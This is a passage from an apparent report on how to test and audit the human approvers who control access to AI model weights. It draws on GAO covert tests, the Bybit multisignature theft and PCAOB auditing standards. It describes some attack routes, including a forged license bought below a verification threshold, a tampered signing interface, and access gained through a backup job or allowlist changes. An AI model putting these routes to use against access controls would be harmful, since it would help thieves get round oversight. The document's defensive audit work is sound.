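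Officials visited all three sites. Two of the companies were denied licenses after the visits raised questions. At the third site, the official accepted the applicant's assurances. According to the trade publication Exchange Monitor, the company promised to build its facilities, hire qualified staff and set up safety procedures after it had the license. GAO then got sellers to commit to supplying several lots of material that together would have exceeded the stricter threshold.

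Three attempts that produced one license are too few to estimate a success rate, since the result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The test is useful for what happened at each visit. All three officials followed the same procedure and went to the site, but the outcome depended on whether they accepted a promise in place of something they could see.

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a later test in which investigators skipped the licensing office, forged a license, sent copies to two vendors and bought radioactive material from both. They chose a quantity small enough that the rules let a vendor rely on a copy of the license, because for larger quantities the vendor must check with the regulator or its database. A seeded request to the licensing office would not have found this weakness, since the office never saw the forgery.

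The same test is a good model of how to run such an exercise safely. GAO's investigators inspected each shipment to confirm what it was, then refused delivery, so the material never left the control of the shipper or vendor. They abandoned a related test of customs checks, partly because some foreign vendors would not use the shipper that GAO had vetted. Another foreign vendor asked the state regulator about the license, though the rules didn't require it. The regulator recognized the forgery and called the FBI, which contacted GAO, and the investigators dropped that purchase too.

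The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees such licenses, declined to order immediate checks because it judged the likely harm from these quantities too small to justify them. GAO disagreed, citing its estimate that a bomb spreading that much material could cause billions of dollars in damage. As of March 2024, the commission did not know when it would finish the rule to close the gap.

### A covert test as an experiment

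GAO's tests can show that a weakness exists but not what makes a gatekeeper careless. To learn that, testers have to vary one thing at a time, as the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman did in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms across 182 countries. The firms set up companies for clients, and international standards call for them to identify those clients because criminals use anonymous companies to hide money. The researchers randomly assigned each email's wording, so some requests looked innocent and others suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

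Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Telling firms about the rules didn't make them more likely to comply, and offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them less likely to. Because each firm received a randomly chosen email, these differences are good evidence about the effect of the wording. The finding that firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States is weaker evidence that location affects compliance, because firms can't be randomly assigned to countries.

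The emails measured only what firms asked for in their replies. A firm could have demanded a passport later, and a firm that never answered may have been suspicious or just busy.

A company could use the same method for its seeded requests. Ruth could write pairs of requests with the same flaw, one attributed to a junior researcher and one to a vice president, and randomly choose which version each approver receives. If approvers refuse the junior researcher far more often, the company has learned that a requester's rank weakens its control. With 60 seeded requests a year, she would detect only a large difference.

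### What the Bybit signers saw

Cryptocurrency firms use quorums much like those that guard model weights. A multisignature wallet releases funds only when a set number of people have each signed the transaction with their own cryptographic key, and nobody can reverse the payment. On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from such a wallet at Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the wallet needed at least three signers, and the attackers changed what those signers saw when they approved the transaction.

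The signers used Safe{Wallet}, a web interface made by another company. The thieves altered the interface to make the theft look like a legitimate transaction, according to Communications of the ACM. DL News reported in *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* that the security firm Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's own.

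Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. In his account, summarized by the blockchain security company CertiK, the team was making a routine transfer between two of its own wallets, and everyone saw the correct address on the correct website. The data changed on its way to the signers' Ledgers, hardware devices that hold a signer's key and have their own screens. Zhou said he had not checked the transaction on the Ledger's screen before signing.

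The web page showed the signers an ordinary transfer, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed what it hid. A fourth signer using the same page would not have helped, because all of the signers missed the problem for the same reason. In the terms of the previous section, the correlation between their misses was close to 1.

Zhou didn't check the Ledger, which was a second source of information. That was a lapse, but checking it might not have saved the money, because such devices sometimes show only a code that means nothing to a reader. The Ethereum Foundation's *Multisig SOP* tells signers to compute the expected codes with a separate tool and compare them with those on the device. *The Custodial Stablecoin Rekt Test* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, draws the same lesson from Bybit and a similar theft at Radiant Capital, and recommends several independent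 checks of a transaction before anyone signs.

Weight access could fail in the same way. An approval page might show "one afternoon on the evaluation cluster" while the service that issues credentials works from a different record. Seeded requests wouldn't reveal this, because the flaws Ruth plants are visible on the page or in the project records. A company can reduce the risk by giving approvers a second program, maintained by other people, that reads the request directly from the credential service. A red team can then test whether approvers look at it.

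### What signers practice

The Security Alliance (SEAL) helps cryptocurrency projects with security. Its *SFC*, a checklist for multisignature wallets, requires signers to receive training and pass a practical skills assessment before they may sign, with a refresher every year. Each signer must verify transactions independently and compare their codes in at least two separate interfaces. The project keeps a record of who approved what, and on what evidence, for three years. SEAL's *Implementation Checklist* includes a form on which a trainer certifies that a signer can verify transactions.

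The drills mostly test whether signers can respond in an emergency, not whether they scrutinize requests. SEAL's checklist requires an emergency rehearsal at least once a year, with a record of the date, the participants, the response times and any problems. *Emergency Procedures*, by Patka, Arone and colleagues, says such a drill should check whether every signer receives the alert, how long it takes to collect enough signatures, and whether the procedures hold up under pressure. A team could do very well on all of these even if its signers approved anything that arrived, and it would look better the faster it collected signatures.

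The Ethereum Foundation requires quarterly signing rehearsals for rarely used wallets so that signers don't forget the steps. If the rehearsed transaction is always good, signers practice approving but not refusing. The foundation does ask signers to confirm that the first person to sign did so willingly and to question any unusual transaction, but it doesn't say to include one in rehearsals.

*Introducing the Security Alliance Wargames Drill Scenario Template* (Patka and Nabben, 2024) explains that SEAL also runs free red-team exercises for projects and has published a template for those that want to run their own. The live exercises take place on a copy of the blockchain, so mistakes lose no real money, according to Devcon's *Running Wargames to Prepare Protocol Teams for Incident Response* (2024). Organizers could therefore safely slip in a bad transaction and see who refuses it. No group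 appears to have published how often its signers refused one. Such a figure would probably overstate how often they would do so in real work, since signers in a scheduled exercise know it is an exercise.

### Rules for an exercise against weight approvers

The company should write down the goal before anyone discusses methods. For example, the testers might have four weeks to obtain approval for access to a particular model, starting with the account of one ordinary researcher who has agreed to take part. *Adversary Simulation and Penetration Testing*, the security firm Sigma Prime's description of its service, recommends settling in writing which systems are in scope, which actions are excluded, whom to call, and when to stop.

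Testers shouldn't threaten or bribe an approver, contact his family or touch his personal accounts, even though a real thief might. They also shouldn't attack systems that the company has no right to test. Bybit's weakness, for example, was in another company's software, which Bybit could not have authorized anyone to attack. A company in that position can ask the supplier to join the exercise, or imitate a compromised supplier on a copy of the system. If it does neither, the final report should list that route as untested.

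The testers should come from outside the approvers' department, and the approvers shouldn't know them. Otherwise the results may be as flattering as those from tests run by the airports' own staff. The terms approvers accepted when they took the role must cover red-team exercises as well as seeded requests.

The block on seeded requests only matches listed request numbers, so it won't protect the real weights if a red team finds a route that uses no listed request. A safer target is a decoy, a model entry whose files contain random numbers and whose credential opens nothing else. The team that trains the models has to vouch for the decoy, because an approver who has never heard of it may ask them. Testers who find a way to the real weights should stop and report it without opening the files.

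The stop conditions need to be specific enough that nobody has to debate them at the time.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| Testers gain access to anything real beyond the agreed scope | They stop, and the company revokes the access |
| An approver is about to call the police or accuse a colleague | Owen tells him about the exercise, and that attempt ends |
| Responders see a real attack on the same systems | The exercise pauses until they know which actions are the testers' |
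| Real requests are waiting because of the exercise | The exercise pauses until the queue clears |
| The next step involves a person or supplier who hasn't agreed | Testers don't take it, and record the route as untested |

Finally, the company needs a separate record for each member of the quorum, including those who refused and those whose votes did not affect the outcome. It should show what was on the member's screen, which records they opened, whom they asked, what they decided and when. The testers keep their own timed log so that someone can later match each of their moves to the members' responses.

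The record should describe what happened before anyone assigns a cause. At TSA, testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or a failure to treat the procedure as important. GAO's auditors found that testers often chose one by default after ruling out the other two. An approver's own explanation, given before the debriefing as Ines's was, is more useful than a cause picked from a fixed list.

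The company should also assign someone to fix the problems the exercise finds, and set a deadline. Otherwise, it may end up with a list of unfixed problems, like TSA's nine vulnerabilities.

### Reading a pass and a failure

If the testers get approval, the company knows that at least one route to the weights was open that month to people with their skills and time. It doesn't know how often that route would work, and it shouldn't assume that the approvers were careless. In an exercise modeled on Bybit, telling the signers to be more vigilant wouldn't fix the misleading screen. The record should show the earliest point at which a different decision or a better tool would have stopped the attack.

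If the testers fail, the company learns less, because a pass shows only that this team didn't find a way in under these rules and within this time. Its value depends on how hard the team tried, so the report should give the hours spent, the access the testers started with and every route they attempted. A pass after two days of clumsy requests is nearly worthless, while a pass after two months of work by experienced attackers who could also target the approval software is real evidence. Even then, it is little guide to the following year, when the software and the approvers may be different.

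GAO's fictitious companies show that the meaning of an approval or a refusal depends on how much effort the attacker made. The investigators had left the premises empty, so the license they obtained is damning evidence that an official approved a business that visibly didn't exist. The two refusals are weak reassurance, since a criminal who furnished an office might have passed those visits. The airport checkpoints' failures are more serious because the auditors who tested them had no special training.

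A quorum can also pass a red-team exercise even if one member approves the bad request. If Ben approves it and Amira refuses, the request is blocked and the company reports a success. The separate records for each approver would show Ben's approval, and whether Amira refused because she found the problem or because the request arrived late on a Friday.

Ruth can use an exercise to decide what to plant next. If the testers got Ben's approval by promising to attach the experiment plan later, much as GAO's third company got its license, she can write 20 requests with the same promise that break the same rule. She can then count how many the approvers refuse, which the red team couldn't tell her.

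## Evidence an auditor of weight access should demand

An outside auditor checking whether people really review requests for model weights is in much the same position as a financial auditor. In a large public company, managers review figures such as a branch's monthly expenses, look into anything odd, and sign when they finish. US law requires the company's outside auditor to report on whether such checks work, and the signature is the easiest thing to check.

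In its 2010 inspections, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these auditors, found that in 46 of 309 audits the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion that the company's controls worked. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), which reports these figures, also says that a sign-off on a manager's review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. The same reasoning applies to an entry in an approval log, since it is also a sign-off.

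### How accountants test a review

The alert includes an example of a better test. Each month, the financial controllers of four company branches compare their expenses with the previous year's figures and the forecast. They investigate any difference above a set threshold and discuss the results with the chief financial officer. The auditor first judges whether the threshold is low enough to catch a serious error and whether these people are competent. Then, for some of the months, he collects the figures a controller used and finds out what steps she took. He repeats the comparison to check whether he reaches the same conclusions, which auditors call reperformance.

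An auditor of weight access can ask an approver what would make her stop and question a request, and check whether she knows enough about the projects to judge it. For a sample of requests, he can find out which records she opened, whom she asked and what she changed, then decide each request himself from the same records.

The auditing standard behind the alert, now called PCAOB's *AS 2201*, has several other rules that fit weight access. Auditors must test a control directly, and may not infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts. An AI company makes the same inference when it argues that its approvals must work because nobody has stolen the weights, though perhaps nobody has tried. The standard also bases the severity of a weakness on whether the control could fail to stop an error, whether or not one has occurred. By that measure, a company whose approvers agree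 to everything has a serious weakness even if every request so far was honest.

Under the same standard, auditors need not test redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an objective. A company that requires two approvals has made redundancy an objective, so an auditor should test each approver's review as well as the quorum's final decision. The standard also distinguishes design faults, such as giving an approver no way to open the project records, from operating faults.

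PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* still listed the alert as of December 2025, but describes such documents as the views of the staff, not as rules. AS 2201 does bind the auditors of public companies. Changes to its paragraph on planning take effect on December 15, 2026, and the agenda in PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed no further project to revise the standard as of November. The alert and AS 2201 both concern financial reporting, so an auditor of weight access would be choosing to borrow from them.

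### Seven kinds of evidence

AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and reperforming the control. Asking people is never enough on its own. The list does not include planting errors, perhaps because ordinary accounts contain enough odd figures to show whether a reviewer notices them. A company may go years without a bad request for its weights, so its auditor needs tests beyond these four. The table starts with the evidence that reveals least about whether approvers scrutinize requests.

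| Evidence | What it can establish | How it could mislead | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Which requests approvers should refuse | People may ignore it | Every version in force that year, and every exception granted |
| Approval log matched with access records | Whether anyone reached the weights without approval | An administrator could edit the records or export only some of them | A fresh extract from both systems, made while the auditor watches |
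| Rejection rates and review times | That some reviews were too short to be real | Approvers can leave a window open or refuse at random | Times for every request, including withdrawn ones |
| Approvers' notes | What an approver claims to have checked | Approvers can paste stock phrases or write notes later | The notes' edit history, and a log of the records each approver opened |
| Blind reperformance | Whether approved requests gave grounds for approval | Staff could repair project records beforehand | Records as they stood on the day, for a sample the auditor draws |
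| Seeded tests | How often approvers refuse bad requests like the planted ones | Testers could plant easy flaws, warn approvers or drop misses | The complete file on every seed |
| Red-team report | Whether skilled attackers found a way through the whole process | The exercise may have been short or its rules narrow | Hours spent, starting access and every route tried |

Good results from the lower rows can't replace the more basic evidence near the top, because the approvers' hit rate doesn't cover anyone who can reach the weights without asking for approval.

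An auditor can find people who bypass approval by matching the approval log with the access records. Suppose the log contains 400 approved requests, each good for one session, and the storage servers recorded 431 sessions that read the weights. Of the 31 extra sessions, 22 are runs of a scheduled backup job with standing permission, six are emergency repairs, and three have no explanation. The three unexplained sessions need immediate investigation. The 22 backup sessions deserve attention too, because a thief who took over the backup job could read the weights without any approver reviewing the access.

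The auditor also has to check how the company produced the two lists. PCAOB inspectors found audit firms that relied on a computer-generated report without testing the query behind it. A query that selects only requests with the status "approved" might leave out those approved through an emergency procedure, and the resulting log would still look complete. Agreement between the two lists proves little if the same administrators can change both. The company can solve this by copying each record, as soon as it is created, to a system those administrators don't control.

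Approvers' notes are useful when they name something the auditor can look up, such as a line in an experiment plan. But they can also lead auditors to keep asking for more notes. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) reports interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and, separately, with their auditors. The staff complained that auditors wanted ever more documentation of reviews, and that detailed notes about a judgment led to more questions and then more notes. They believed the extra paperwork no longer made the reviews better.

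These were the people who had to do the paperwork, and bodies linked to accountants and financial executives paid for the study. Most of those interviewed also thought the law had improved financial reporting. Their complaint is still plausible for weight access. If an auditor demands a paragraph for every approval, a careless approver can write one as easily as a careful one. The log of opened records is better evidence to ask for because it takes no writing.

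### Repeating the decision

Blind reperformance works best when two people do it independently. The auditor draws 50 approved requests and mixes in 10 refused ones, and the company removes the decisions and notes. Two reviewers who know the policy then decide each request from the project records as they stood at the time. If the records have changed since, the company has to restore the old versions so that the reviewers judge the same evidence the approver had.

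If both reviewers would have refused the same six of the 50 approved requests (12%), the share of all approvals that lacked proper grounds is probably between 5% and 24%, given the small sample. This share is not a miss rate.

The reviewers may also disagree about some requests. If one would have refused four more and the other would have approved them, the policy is probably too vague on that point, and the auditor shouldn't blame the approver. He should also ask the approver about the six before counting them. She may have attended the meeting where the team planned the experiment, which the records wouldn't show, though she should have written that down.

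This kind of review can show that the control is failing without any planted requests. Under AS 2201, concluding that a control is failing generally takes less evidence than concluding that it works. A sample full of one-word justifications would be enough to show failure.

### The file on seeded tests

An outside auditor who accepts the results of a company's own seeded requests, such as those planted by Ruth's internal audit department, is relying on somebody else's work. The PCAOB staff criticized firms for relying on others' work carelessly. One firm accepted an internal audit department's tests of revenue controls without repeating any, and had no record of what was tested or when. The standard allows such reliance only to the extent that the testers are competent and objective. Testers are less objective if they report to the people responsible for the control, so Ruth should not report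 to the security executive who runs the approvals.

The auditor should ask Ruth for a file that contains the following.

| Item | What the auditor can detect with it |
|---|---|
| Every listed seed, including withdrawn ones and those that approvers recognized as tests | Misses that somebody dropped from the results |
| The flaw, the rule it breaks and a difficulty rating made before filing | Results that rest on easy seeds |
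| Each approver's decision, questions and opened records | A quorum that depends on one careful person |
| Planted good requests, and real requests wrongly refused | Approvers who refuse anything odd |
| Misses and upper confidence bounds, overall and for each flaw | An average that hides a serious weakness |
| Who wrote each seed, whom they report to and who else knew | Testers who favor the approvers, and leaks |
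| What the company did after each miss, with dates | Problems that nobody fixed |
| Changes to approvers, rules or software since the last test | Results that no longer apply |

Withdrawing seeds is the easiest way to improve a score. If approvers grant eight of 64 bad requests, the miss rate is 12.5%. Testers who decide afterward that four of those eight were "ambiguous" can report four misses in 60, or 7%. Some seeds really are ambiguous, and a company should drop those. The auditor can check when the testers withdrew each seed and whether they already knew the result. He can also count every disputed seed as a miss. If his conclusion stays the same, he doesn't need to settle the disputes.

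The auditor should also repeat the testers' check that an approver could have found each flaw, for at least all the misses and a dozen hits. If nearly every flaw is obvious from the first line of its request, the hit rate shows only that approvers read first lines.

For each miss, the file should show an action that fits the cause. For example, after Ines accepted Farid's excuse about a slow interface, Owen suggested clearer wording for the policy. The file should give the date of the new wording, the results of a few more seeds with the same kind of excuse, and evidence that someone reviewed real requests that approvers had granted because of a requester's explanation.

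A seeding program that ends in June can't by itself show whether approvers scrutinize requests in December. The PCAOB's inspectors faulted an audit firm that tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year-end and then only asked whether anything had changed. If a company plants bad requests in the spring and replaces its approval software in September, the auditor needs results from a new batch planted after the change.

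### Whether the auditor should plant requests too

An auditor could go further and plant bad requests of her own without telling the company's security team. The main reason is that a company's own testers may make its controls look better than they are, as local testers did at US airports, even if they don't mean to. Members of an AI company's security team may work beside the approvers every day, and some may have access to the weights, so the approvals should guard against them too. AS 2201 also directs auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

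The objections to seeding bad requests are mostly about safety. A hidden channel for putting false requests into the weight-access queue is a new weakness, even if a block keeps those requests from granting any access. An attacker who broke into the auditor's systems could use the channel to learn which excuses the approvers accept. Security staff who didn't know about the tests might call the police about an innocent employee or, after a few false alarms, dismiss a real attack as another audit.

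An outsider also knows too little about the company's projects to write convincing requests, and approvers may refuse hers simply because they read strangely. The company can't treat the auditor's seeded requests as its own supervision either, because under AS 2201 an auditor's procedures are not part of the company's controls. If the company left all the testing to an annual audit, nobody would check its approvers between audits.

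Most of these dangers are manageable if a few people know about the tests. The board's audit committee could authorize them in writing, since the auditor has no right to file false requests without the company's permission. Owen, one security responder and the engineer who maintains the block would know, as they do for Ruth's tests, but the rest of the security team would not. Ruth could supply 40 realistic drafts, and the auditor could pick 15, alter them and file them on dates she chooses.

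The auditor could then compare her results with the company's. Suppose approvers missed three of Ruth's 45 seeds and six of the auditor's 15. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 200 times. The auditor's seeds might have been harder, so she should compare seeds with the same type of flaw and similar difficulty. If the gap remained, she would have reason to suspect that approvers were getting warnings about Ruth's tests or had learned to recognize her style.

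An auditor should at least be free to plant some deliberately bad requests, and should note in the audit report if the company forbids this.

### Two invented labs

Two hypothetical AI companies, Alder and Birch, require two approvals for every request for weights, and each handled 400 genuine requests last year. Alder's approvers granted every request, and its log matches its access records. Alder has never planted a bad request. Birch planted 60, and its approvers granted four.

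Alder's record is consistent both with approvers who never read a request and with excellent approvers who never received a bad one. If one request in a thousand is bad, there is about a two-thirds chance that none arrived all year.

The absence of any refusals is weak evidence against careful review, because careful approvers sometimes refuse good requests by mistake. Approvers who wrongly refused 2% of good requests would go a year of 400 requests without a refusal only about once in 3,000 years. If they wrongly refused one in 200, this would happen in about 13% of years. Alder's approvers therefore almost never object to anything, unless they settle their doubts with the requester before she files. The auditor should ask for evidence of such conversations.

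He should then offer to reperform a sample of decisions and to plant some bad requests. If Alder refuses, he can't give an opinion. Under the PCAOB standard, a company that restricts the scope of an audit leaves its auditor two choices, which are to disclaim an opinion or to withdraw. An auditor of Alder could sign this:

> Alder's systems recorded two approvals for each of 400 requests for model weights last year. We found no case of anyone accessing the weights without an approved request. Alder has no evidence that its approvers would refuse a request that breaks its rules, and it did not allow us to test this. We give no opinion on whether the approvals protect the weights.

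Birch's file shows 12 planted requests for each of five flaws.

| Flaw | Bad requests planted | Granted by the quorum | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive duration | 12 | 0 | 22% |
| Unapproved destination | 12 | 0 | 22% |
| Expired project | 12 | 0 | 22% |
| Requester without need | 12 | 1 | 34% |
| Purpose that doesn't match the plan | 12 | 3 | 53% |
| All | 60 | 4 | 15% |

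Birch also withdrew a seed after its approvers had granted it, because two lawyers disagreed about the rule. Counting that seed as a miss raises the miss rate from 7% to 8% and the upper bound from 15% to about 16%, so the auditor needn't decide who was right.

The breakdown by flaw is more worrying. Birch's approvers catch faults that show up in a form or a list, but a thief could write a request that fits the form and give a false purpose. The auditor of Birch could sign this:

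> Birch planted 60 requests that each broke a written rule, and its approvers granted four. If their true miss rate on this mix of requests were above 15%, they would grant four or fewer less than 5% of the time. They granted three of the 12 requests whose purpose did not match the experiment plan, so we do not consider the approvals a reliable defense against such requests. We did not test requests that break no rule. These findings apply to the approvers, rules and software in use on December 31.

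Birch's board decides whether 15% is good enough. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective without working every time. But a company can correct its published accounts after an error, while it can't undo the theft of its weights, so a board might reasonably want a stricter limit than an accountant would.

Birch has better evidence about its approvers, though Alder's may be better at the job. A newspaper could report that Birch's staff granted four bad requests, but it would have nothing to report about Alder. If regulators or customers punish companies for the misses they disclose, companies will learn not to look for them. An auditor can counter this by reporting the absence of any test as a finding, in the same section as Birch's misses.

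### What laws and proposals ask for

In the European Union, the main document is a code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Following it is optional because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement of the Act's rules on these models was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

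The security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the right subject. *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, explains that providers must protect their models against unauthorized access and theft for as long as the models exist. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the appropriate measures depend on a "Security Goal" that the company specifies, and include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. In the code's opening principles, signatories also recognize that it is important to continuously assess whether their measures work.

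An auditor could argue from this last principle that a company with only a log has never assessed its approvals. But the principle doesn't mention approvers, and the company could answer that it assesses its security in other ways. A company that has signed the code should also compare its approval process with the code's security measures, which are more specific than the principles.

With its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, Illinois became the third state after California and New York to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. The act also requires an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the audit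 requirement starts on January 1, 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. California's and New York's laws have no such requirement. The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. How much an auditor can verify about approvals will depend on what the auditor checks the company against. The act requires large developers to publish a framework, which Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks. According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, the framework must address cybersecurity and internal governance, among other things.

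Suppose a company promises in its framework that a second employee approves every request for weights. An auditor who checked only whether the company kept that promise could find two names on every log entry and report full compliance. Alder would pass such an audit. If the company instead promised that approvers "examine" each request, the auditor would have a reason to test whether they do. A company that wants a meaningful audit could make the stronger promise, but it would then risk a penalty for breaking it. A better solution would be for regulators to specify what evidence an auditor needs before accepting that a human check works.

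The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at some two dozen organizations. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a company's claims about safety and security, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and includes model theft among the risks auditors should cover. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the lowest level, which it equates with current best practice, as a starting point for the industry, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The upper two are not yet feasible.

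Several of the paper's eight design principles would support testing human approvers, though none calls for it as the paper summarizes them. Under these principles, auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and should have access to governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, so Birch's auditor names the approvers, rules and software.

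The code's principles, the Illinois audit duty and the paper would all allow seeded tests, but none clearly requires them. Until a regulator does, an auditor will have to ask for the tests and explain why the log isn't enough.

### The case for spending the money elsewhere

A skeptical head of security might object that the company is measuring a weak safeguard when it could be replacing it. Most researchers who request the weights only want the results of experiments on them. If engineers built a service that ran approved experiments and returned only the results, perhaps 300 of a company's 400 access requests would become unnecessary. Software could then make the simplest checks on the rest.

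The auditing standard AS 2201 supports part of this argument. It generally treats automated controls as less risky than those that depend on a person, provided the company controls who can change the software. Once auditors have tested a fully automated check, they may rely on it in later years without repeating the test if they verify that it hasn't changed. Ruth's one test that the software refuses expired projects would therefore remain valid until somebody edited the program.

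At Birch, software could take over the checks on duration, destination and project dates, which would save Ruth 36 seeds a year, or about 108 hours at three hours each. It would not have stopped any of the four bad requests that the approvers granted, because catching those required judging a person's role or purpose. The approvers' measured miss rate would also rise from 7% to 17%, because the same four misses would come from 24 seeds instead of 60.

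Automation can also move the problem to the data the software relies on. AS 2201 notes that an automated check may depend on tables of data. If the software approves any server on a list, a thief can try to get her own server added, and somebody has to approve the addition. The company should then plant bad requests to change the list as well.

Seeding is less useful when there are fewer requests. If an organization has 100 real requests a year, adding 60 seeds would make more than a third of the queue fake, and approvers would soon treat every request as a probable test. With ten seeds and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 26%. But at that volume, an independent reviewer who spent half an hour on each request could reperform every decision in about 50 hours, and a security engineer could sit beside each researcher during the access.

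The skeptic is therefore right that a company should first remove the requests it doesn't need and automate the checks that software can make, and only then decide how much to spend on testing people. The auditor's demand for evidence applies to the requests that people still have to approve. If the company believes that its technical limits would stop a thief even if both approvers granted her request, it can say so and stop listing approval among its safeguards. The auditor would then test those limits instead of the approvers.
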